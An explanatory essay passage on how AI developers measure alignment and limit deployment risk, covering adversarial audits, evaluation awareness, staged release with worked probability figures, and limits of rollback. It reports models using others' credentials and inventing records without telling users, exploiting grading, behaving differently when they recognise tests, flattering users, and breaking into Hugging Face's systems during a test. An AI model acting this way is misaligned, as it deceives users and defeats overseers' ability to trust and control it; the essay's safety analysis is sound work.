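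OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company uses adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. In these audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials and inventing records without telling the user. An audit like this can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because the agents search for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones.

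Outsiders may soon learn more about how well such tests work. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit grading (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish, with each test's results, how easily models recognise it as a test. Readers could then give less weight to a good score on a test that models recognise easily.

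### Gradual release and reversal

A developer can also limit the harm from a wrong prediction by releasing a model to a few users, monitoring the results, and expanding access only if nothing goes wrong. The limit on how many people are exposed then serves as the safety margin. This approach is especially useful against evaluation awareness, because statements about being tested appeared much less often in the six OpenAI models' output during real work than during tests.

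Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a new version misbehaves in one of every 1,000. If the developer takes four days to notice and withdraw it, a full release produces 40,000 bad conversations. Starting with 1% of conversations reduces that to 400 over the same four days. The smaller release still produces 100 cases a day, which gives the developer a good chance of finding the problem.

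The usefulness of a small first release depends on what the developer monitors, as the GPT-4o update shows. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release, and the update passed because the company was monitoring whether users liked the model. The first users may also be atypical. CNA reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers before expanding access to other approved customers over the following weeks. Releasing a model to such a group can reveal accidents and faults but little about what a criminal would do with it, because the vetting is meant to keep criminals out.

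Reversing a release works well only if the developer can undo most of the harm. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo what someone had done on the model's advice in the meantime. That probably matters little if the model gave a flattering answer, but bad advice in a mental health crisis may do permanent harm.

Gradual release is least useful for harms that are rare, sudden and irreversible. Suppose one conversation in 10 million helps someone cause a disaster. Releasing the model to 1% of conversations for 30 days covers 3 million conversations, and the chance of at least one disaster is:

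1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 26%

The developer will probably see no disaster before it expands access. With a clean record, it will expand, and can then expect about one disaster a day. It would have to keep access at 1% for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. Even then, the warning would come too late, because it would be the kind of disaster the developer wants to avoid.

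Gradual release can still help if less serious warning signs are much more common than the disaster. If there were 1,000 suspicious attempts for each successful one, the 30-day release would produce about 300 suspicious attempts, and the developer could tighten its safeguards in time. This would work only if the developer knew which attempts to look for and the attackers were among the early users.

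OpenAI's framework covers only risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual release protects least against such harms, so the company needs most of its safety margin for them before release. For some models, a margin applied just before release may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in comments quoted by Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm in training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, when the models still had no outside users.
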